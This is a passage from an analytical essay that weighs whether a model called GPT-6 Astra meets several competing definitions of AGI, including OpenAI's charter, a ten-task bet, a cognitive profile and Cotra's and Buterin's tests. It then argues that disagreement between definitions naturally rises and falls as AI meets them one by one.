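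When Astra came out, Marcus wrote that no AI had succeeded at any of the ten tasks, as far as he knew. The panel hasn't ruled on Astra, so most of the tasks are untested rather than failed. ARC-AGI-3 suggests that Astra can learn simple games very efficiently, but the bet covers almost any video game, including ones that move in real time and take dozens of hours. The Navier–Stokes work suggests that Astra may be close to passing the proof-conversion task, which requires converting 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics. The judges might also accept the Navier–Stokes solution as a Nobel-standard discovery, but it came from the internal model. AI may therefore complete two of the tasks meant for the best humans before some of the ones meant for ordinary adults.

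### Verdicts

Astra probably doesn't meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. It completed well under half of AutomationBench, its reliability drops sharply on longer work, and it doesn't do physical work such as cleaning offices or laying bricks. Newer models probably fail too, since neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 met Epoch AI's standard for an employee. This conclusion is fairly secure if physical work counts, but less so for computer work alone, because nobody has tested any of these models on a representative sample of it and the charter doesn't say how to measure "most".

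Halperin suggests looking at real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. He expects each additional percentage point of economic growth to raise them by about one point, and Astra's release hardly moved them. That shows investors weren't expecting AI to produce a huge boom soon. It is weak evidence about whether Astra meets the charter's definition, since investors could think AI will do most work and still expect adoption to take twenty years.

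Astra has not been tested on Hendrycks and colleagues' cognitive profile. It would presumably beat GPT-5's 57%, because it does very well on unfamiliar puzzles and on finding details in long texts. It is less clear how it would do on long-term memory storage, where GPT-5 scored zero. OpenAI's launch post describes an experimental feature that lets Astra keep notes and search its earlier work. Brockman told Stratechery that writing things down goes "unreasonably far", and he regards the location of a system's memories as a detail.

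Hendrycks and colleagues probably wouldn't count the model's notes as memory, since they treat outside aids as hiding a weak memory. If they gave the model zero for storage again, it couldn't score above 90% even with full marks for everything else. If they counted the notes, it might get most of the storage points. A perfect score seems unlikely either way, but this is a guess, since nobody has reported running the test.

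Astra clearly fails Cotra's test, because people run the power stations and chip factories it depends on and no robots are ready to take over. Nobody has tried Buterin's test, which would put Astra in charge of a large number of good robot bodies, but a model that can't reliably finish a long office project is very unlikely to keep a civilisation going.

| Standard | GPT-6 Astra | Would newer models change the verdict? |
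|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas) | Passes | No |
| A $1 billion company (Huang in March) | Not tested | No known example |
| OpenAI's charter | Probably fails | Not yet |
| Cognitive profile | Not tested; probably below 100% | Unknown |
| Eight of the ten tasks | Not judged | Unknown |
| Buterin | Not tested; very probably fails | Very unlikely |
| Cotra | Fails | No |

Judging the model with all its software rather than alone could change its score on the cognitive profile by up to 10 points, but it makes no difference to Cotra's test.

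### Is the disagreement a bad sign?

Huxiu argues that the dispute shows AGI hasn't arrived, because people would stop arguing if it had. That would be a reasonable inference if there were only one definition of AGI, but there are several.

Suppose there are six definitions and AI meets them one at a time. After it has met *k* of them, the number of pairs of definitions that give opposite answers is

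*k* × (6 − *k*)

The number of disagreeing pairs is 0 at the start, then 5, 8, 9, 8 and 5 as AI meets the definitions one by one, and 0 again once it has met all six. Disagreement rises and then falls even though nobody has changed their definition. So the argument over Astra suggests that AI hasn't met every definition, as Huxiu's essay concludes, but it can't show that AI has met none.

The calculation doesn't show that the concept is meaningful, either, because six definitions chosen at random would produce the same pattern. A better test of whether "AGI" is empty is whether people still disagree once they have settled on one meaning, and often they don't. OpenAI and ARC Prize agree that Astra scored 99.9% with the adapted setup, and Marcus and Brundage agreed on ten tasks while betting against each other. Nobody involved seems to think that Astra could run a chip factory alone.

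Some disagreement remains, especially over the charter, where two people with the same data can reach different conclusions because they weigh the work differently. Johnson's questions about "smarter than humans" can't be answered until someone chooses which humans and tasks to compare. Better models won't make these definitions less vague. But most of the disagreement in September was between people who used different standards or didn't state one.

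Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, has compared AGI to the Bay Area, which is clear from far away but vague on arrival. Someone in London who says they are moving to the Bay Area has told their friends roughly where they will be. Once they land, a taxi driver needs to know whether they want Berkeley or San Jose. The name still refers to a real region, even though people disagree about its borders, but it isn't specific enough for the next decision.

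The comparison fits the argument over Astra well, but it understates the disagreement. Berkeley and San Jose are only about an hour apart by car, whereas Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived several years ago and Lee's median forecast for self-sufficient AI is about fifty years away.
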